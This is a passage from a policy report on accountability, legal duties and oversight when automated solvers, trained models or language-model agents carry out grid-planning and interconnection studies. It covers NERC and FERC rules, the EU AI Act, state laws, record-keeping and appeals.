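Random audits cover items that reviewers would otherwise never see, so in the application example they are the only one of these remedies aimed directly at the 80 unflagged defects. They work slowly when errors are rare, and they have to continue after a few clean results because the software, the grid and the applications all change. Random audits complement seeded errors because audits can show that the tool is failing to flag defects, while seeded errors can show that reviewers are dismissing real flags.

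An engineer needs regular practice to stay able to do a study without the tool, and none of the measures above provides it. After the 2003 blackout, NERC called for control-room staff to get at least five days a year of emergency training and drills with realistic simulations. Planning departments could adopt a smaller version, in which each engineer does one modest connection study a year from the raw data. She would choose which failures to test and which upgrades to propose, and see the software's result only at the end. Her study would also serve as a blind check on the tool, which makes the days it takes easier to justify when applicants are waiting.

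## Legal duties and accountability

The organisation that issues an automated study is usually accountable for any mistakes that reviewers miss. Most grid-planning law places duties on organisations such as MISO and PJM, and those duties are the same whether an engineer, a solver or a language-model agent did the work.

### From vendor to operator to regulator

Suppose a bug in SUGAR, the solver that MISO uses for connection studies, made MISO charge a developer for an upgrade its power station did not need. The developer's dispute would be with MISO, because MISO's *tariff*, the rules and prices that FERC has approved, sets out how MISO must study projects and divide costs. Pearl Street, which makes SUGAR, answers to MISO under their contract and has no such duty to the developer. FERC has to follow the Federal Power Act, and a developer who thinks FERC decided wrongly can go to a federal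 appeals court.

Spectrum vendors are closer to the regulator, since the FCC approves each company's frequency-coordination system and can refuse to renew the approval.

Developers rarely receive financial compensation for their losses and can more realistically hope for a corrected study. Grid operators' tariffs commonly exclude liability for ordinary negligence, and a non-profit operator such as MISO would have to pass the cost of any damages on to its own members and customers.

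The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will expose software vendors more directly to liability. It treats software as a product and will let a person injured by defective software claim against its maker without proving negligence. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive covers only individuals who suffer injury, damage to property or loss of data, so a wind developer who paid too much for an upgrade could not claim under it.

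### What NERC's standards require of a plan

NERC's planning standard, TPL-001-5.1, applies to transmission planners and planning coordinators, the organisations responsible for planning each part of the North American grid. Most of the standard became enforceable on 1 July 2023, according to Texas RE's *TPL-001-5.1 Implementation Plan* (2024).

NERC's *Petition of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation for Approval of Erratum* (2020) contains a standard that requires planners to assess the grid every year. They must assess it at peak demand one or two years ahead, at peak demand five years ahead, at a time of lower demand, and in at least one later year. For the near-term cases, they must also vary an assumption, such as the demand forecast, by enough to make a measurable difference. They then simulate a list of failures, and if the grid would breach the standard's limits, they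 must write a plan to fix the problem. They don't need a plan if the grid would breach the limits in only one of the varied cases, so they can find a weakness under higher demand without having to plan a fix.

The standard does not distinguish between tools. In the AgentiGrid tests, agents stopped early and missed an outage after which no workable schedule existed. A planner who relied on such an agent would be responsible for the omission. The standard also requires a rationale for the choice of failures, and the fact that an agent picked them would be a poor rationale.

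It is less clear whether a planner could rely on a neural network trained to imitate a solver. The standard calls for studies based on "computer simulation models", which might include such a network, but it sets no limit on the network's error. A cautious planner would use a solver to confirm the cases that determine its decision.

NERC and its regional bodies enforce the standard through audits, spot checks and investigations, and grade violations by severity. For example, leaving out one of the five things the grid model has to represent, which include existing equipment and forecast demand, is a lower-severity violation, while leaving out four is severe. Federal law allows penalties of more than $1 million a day for each violation.

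Connection studies come under a separate standard, FAC-002. NERC's *FAC-002-3* (2022) required planners to study how a new connection would affect the grid, using power-flow, short-circuit and stability studies as necessary. The studies had to include the planners' assumptions and the alternatives they considered. FERC's *Order Approving Reliability Standards FAC–001–4 and FAC–002–4* (2022) approved the current version. Hayes explains in *FAC-002-4 Interconnection Studies with an IBR Focus* that NERC updated the standard to deal with solar farms, wind turbines and batteries, and that the update took effect in January 2024.

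These standards protect reliability but do not decide who pays for upgrades. In the earlier three-bus example, a missing entry in the list of failures moved $7.5 million of an upgrade's cost from one power station to another. The grid would be just as reliable whichever station paid for the upgrade, so an auditor who checked only the finished grid would have no reason to object.

A plan can also comply with the standards and still fail in conditions they don't cover. *NERC Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025) describes a new standard for extreme heat and cold, which fills a gap in TPL-001-5.1. FERC ordered that work in June 2023. The loss of data-centre load in Virginia exposed another gap, although TPL-001-5.1 does bar planners from relying on such disconnections to bring the grid within its steady-state limits.

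NERC's and FERC's 2026 work on computational loads treats AI data centres as customers of the grid and does not set rules for AI as a planning tool. Rosner's letter encouraging grid operators to automate their studies is one commissioner's recommendation, and it does not discuss how a developer could contest an automated result.

### Contesting a study before FERC

In the three-bus example, plant A should have paid $15 million, but the study omitted the failure of line 2–3, which raised A's bill to $22.5 million. A's cheapest remedy is to report the error to the grid operator. In MISO, A can rerun the study with MISO's own models, find the omission, and ask for a correction.

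If the operator disagrees, A can ask it to file the connection agreement with FERC unsigned. A then keeps its place in the queue while FERC decides the disputed terms, and the operator has to show that they are just and reasonable. A can also file a complaint under section 206 of the Federal Power Act, but then A has to prove that the operator broke its tariff, or that the tariff itself is unjust, unreasonable or unduly discriminatory. Whoever loses has 30 days to ask FERC for a rehearing and can then go to an appeals court.

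A would have a good case, because the operator's rules required the operator to simulate the failure. A's position would be much weaker if it objected to an engineering judgment, such as how much power nearby wind farms are assumed to produce in the summer case. FERC tends to accept such judgments when the operator has followed its tariff.

Even a developer with a good case may give up. Plant B's developer would oppose the correction because it would raise B's bill from $7.5 million to $15 million. The Federal Power Act sets no firm deadline for deciding a complaint, and A's deposits may fall due before the decision.

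The type of software affects what A can prove. If a trained model had produced the cost shares, A could still run a solver to show that they were wrong. But without access to the model, A could not show why they were wrong or whether the same fault affected other applicants.

In most of Texas, disputes over connection terms go to the state commission instead of FERC, although NERC's standards apply there too.

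### Whether the EU AI Act covers planning tools

The EU's AI Act places duties on the *provider*, which develops an AI system or sells it under its own name, and on the *deployer*, which uses it. The strictest duties apply to *high-risk* systems. Under Annex III, these include systems that the provider intends as *safety components* in the "management and operation" of certain essential networks, including electricity supply and critical digital infrastructure.

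These duties will apply from 2 December 2027. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to ERTICO's *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) explains that a system already in use before December 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly. A system used by a public authority must comply by 2 August 2030. A utility that retrains its model every year will have to judge when retraining changes the design significantly, and a state-owned grid company will need to know whether it counts as a public authority.

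A tool must also meet the Act's definition of an AI system, which covers systems that infer how to produce their outputs and excludes programs that only follow rules people wrote. SUGAR would therefore probably fall outside it. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition also exclude some trained models that only speed up established physical simulations, which might exempt certain neural proxies. An agent built on a language model clearly meets the definition.

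On a narrow reading, however, even a planning agent is not high-risk. Under the July amendments, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of people or property. The amendments exclude systems meant solely for purposes such as performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) calls this test narrower than the previous one. A program that looks for the cheapest set of power lines fits the exclusion well. The phrase "management and operation" also suggests a network that is already running rather than one being planned.

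The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) support this reading. They classify an infrastructure system as high-risk only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity, and they exclude tools that only inform people or optimise cost. They give a program that predicts load on a communications network as an example of a system that is not high-risk.

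The European Commission's examples for electricity include a program that forecasts imbalances between supply and demand for periods such as 15 minutes. The Commission acknowledges that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability and interrupt supply, but does not classify the program as high-risk, because the link to harm is not direct. A demand forecast for 2038 has a much less direct link to injury.

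The wider reading relies on another part of the definition. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a system can also be a safety component if its failure would endanger health, safety or property, even if nobody intended it to have a safety function. A planning tool that missed an overload could contribute to a blackout, which can kill people who depend on medical equipment.

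Some of the Commission's examples of high-risk systems also do not control infrastructure directly. One only predicts sewage overflows that could affect drinking water. Another looks for anomalies in grid data to support decisions about load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns. A connection study likewise checks for dangerous conditions and reports them to the people who decide.

These examples are hard to reconcile with others in the same draft. In one of those, a similar tool that flags anomalies for a grid operator to check is not high-risk, because it only enriches the operator's decision. Yet Cuatrecasas reports that, according to the Commission, human involvement does not by itself prevent a high-risk classification. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) state that they are not binding and that only the EU's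 Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The narrow reading is stronger for planning and allocation tools. For critical infrastructure, the draft accepts only six safety functions, such as detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting harm, and supervising another safety system. Drawing up a construction plan is not one of them. A model that screens failures for a control room is harder to classify, and the result could depend on how the provider describes it. It might be high-risk if sold to prevent dangerous overloads, but not if sold to save engineers time.

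Even a clear safety component counts only if a national government has designated the organisation using it as a *critical entity* under a separate directive. Two neighbouring utilities could therefore use the same software under different rules. A designated utility does not have to tell the vendor about its status, but it can require compliance with the Act in its contract.

Telecoms networks are on the list of critical digital infrastructure, but the draft's focus on physical harm and damage may exclude their most serious failures. The Rogers outage interfered with emergency calls without physically damaging the network. A trained model that caused a similar outage might not be high-risk under the draft, because its job was to configure the network, not to protect anyone physically.

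### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk tool to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand the tool's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system. The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Osborne Clarke (2026) lists further duties on risk management, data governance, technical documentation and cybersecurity.

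Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers much of what a reviewer needs, but it doesn't set a minimum time for each decision or require a workable alternative plan. A deployer could appoint a qualified engineer with full authority to refuse and then give her 60 studies to approve by the end of the week. A regulator might argue that this isn't effective oversight, but would have to decide how many studies one engineer can properly review in that time.

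### Guidance and state laws

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written with eight other security agencies, covers AI in systems that monitor and control physical equipment. Its four principles are to understand AI and its risks, consider whether AI suits the task better than established tools, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and failsafes.

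Operators should keep a person in the loop where AI controls equipment, decide in advance how poor the AI's performance can get before they return to a conventional system, and include ways to bypass the AI in their emergency procedures. They should also log the time, inputs and outputs of the AI's decisions under an identity separate from any human user's, so that an investigator can tell whether an AI agent or an engineer changed a line's rating.

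Under the guidance, operators should also use contracts to make vendors more accountable. Vendors should explain which AI features a product contains and where the models run, and tell customers if they find signs that the AI can give improper advice. Operators should be able to switch the AI features off. If SUGAR contained such features, a notification clause would oblige Pearl Street to tell MISO about a fault that might have affected past studies.

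The guidance from CISA and its partners is explicitly voluntary. A utility can still make parts of it binding on a vendor by contract, and a court might use it as evidence of what a careful operator would do. Planners would have to adapt the guidance because it focuses on control systems, while they mostly work on business networks.

Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, published guidance on the ethical use of AI in May 2025. Ofgem asks energy companies to use AI in a safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable way, with controls proportionate to the risk. Because the guidance covers fairness, it is more relevant to an allocation tool that disadvantages some customers than the security agencies' guidance is. It creates no new legal duties, but companies must still comply with their licences whatever software they use.

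Montana's Senate Bill 212, which became law in 2025, requires the deployer of an AI system that wholly or partly controls critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk-management policy. The policy must consider a recognised framework, such as the one from the US standards institute NIST, but the deployer can write it after starting to use the system. The duty probably does not apply to a tool that drafts a plan or calculates a connection charge, because such a tool does not control any equipment.

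California's SB 833, a bill introduced in 2025, would go further by requiring state agencies in charge of critical infrastructure to have a person monitor AI systems in real time, and to review and approve any plan or action an AI system proposes before it takes effect. The bill comes closer than Montana's law to covering planning software, but it would apply to state agencies, and most Californians get their power from companies.

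### What each kind of rule misses

NERC tests the plan, while the AI Act would regulate the planning agent and the people who use it. The table assumes that the agent is high-risk under the Act, but it probably is not.

| Problem | NERC's standards | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The plan breaches a grid limit in a listed failure | Violation, if someone reruns the case | May go unnoticed if the tool's documents are in order |
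| A solver uses a plausible but wrong line rating | May go unnoticed, because the study passes | A conventional solver is probably outside the Act |
| The demand forecast is far too high | The plan passes | The Act does not decide which customers will really build |
| The agent keeps no log of its commands | No specific rule for agents | Violation |
| The reviewer has no authority to reject the result | Not covered | Violation |
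| The wrong applicant pays for an upgrade | Not covered, but the applicant can go to FERC | Not covered |

A vendor can't escape rules about results by calling its product something other than AI. These rules also work when nobody understands how the tool reached its answer. But they depend on someone repeating the calculation, and an auditor who samples a few studies may miss a bad one. A poor tool can also pass for years if the grid has enough spare capacity to hide its mistakes.

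Rules about the system can require safeguards before anything goes wrong. They suit agents in particular, because an agent may change a file without the change showing in the finished report. But a company can keep perfect logs and train its reviewers well, and still publish a plan based on the wrong forecast.

The FCC's spectrum certification combines the two approaches, and grid regulators could certify connection-study software in the same way. For planning, regulators could sensibly apply the result tests to every tool, and also require logs and version records when a trained model or an agent has contributed. They would still need to examine the forecast separately, because neither the tests nor the records would establish whether it is right.

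### Records, reasons and appeal

An applicant who wants to contest a study needs enough information to repeat it. If the study used a solver, the applicant needs the grid model, the list of simulated failures, the software version, its settings and any changes engineers made by hand. If a trained model contributed, the operator also has to keep the exact version used, because retraining can change the model's outputs.

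When a language-model agent runs a study, the operator should save the request, every command the agent gave, and the files from before and after its work. The agent may respond differently to the same request a second time, but another engineer can rerun the solver on the saved files and get the same numbers.

The legal minimums for keeping records are shorter than the decade it may take to plan and build a power line. TPL-001-5.1 requires planners to keep evidence for three calendar years, and the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Grid operators should keep the records behind a plan at least until the line is in service and the final bills are settled, since digital storage costs very little compared with a mistaken upgrade.

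Applicants also need reasons specific enough to check, rather than a statement that "the system found insufficient capacity". For example, plant A's applicant could check a statement that line 1–3 would have to carry 500 MW, against its limit of 250 MW, if line 2–3 failed, and that the plant's 150 MW contribution makes the applicant responsible for half of the $30 million upgrade.

European electricity law already requires a grid company that refuses access for lack of capacity to give substantiated reasons based on objective technical and economic criteria. The applicant can complain to the national regulator, which normally has two months to decide. This duty to give reasons is important because the AI Act's right to an explanation excludes critical infrastructure. The duty also applies if the refusal came from a conventional solver.

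Annex III of the AI Act also covers systems that public authorities use to decide whether individuals qualify for essential public benefits and services. This might include a model that approved or refused broadband vouchers for poor households, and a refused household could then ask for an explanation. A model that ranked districts for new fibre probably would not be covered, because it does not assess individuals.

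In the United States, federal agencies must give a reasoned explanation for their decisions, and courts can set aside arbitrary ones. The unpublished cost model that NTIA reportedly used to review broadband plans would be a good candidate for such a challenge, since a state can't easily contest a limit it can't reproduce. PJM and MISO are not government agencies, so their applicants depend on the tariff and on FERC for explanations of decisions.

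People outside the formal process have the weakest rights. Under TPL-001-5.1, a planner must send its assessment results to neighbouring planners within 90 days. Other organisations with duties under NERC's standards can ask for the results if they have a reliability-related need. If a recipient comments, the planner must reply in writing within 90 days but need not change the plan. Counties and households have no equivalent right under the standard. A resident whose home is wrongly left off a state's broadband list cannot file a challenge to have it added.

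An appeal also has to finish while the decision can still change. A grid operator could pause the payment deadlines for any applicant who shows that a study probably broke a written rule, such as by leaving out a failure it was required to test. To discourage applicants from using appeals to hold their place in the queue, it could charge them for the extra study if the result doesn't change.
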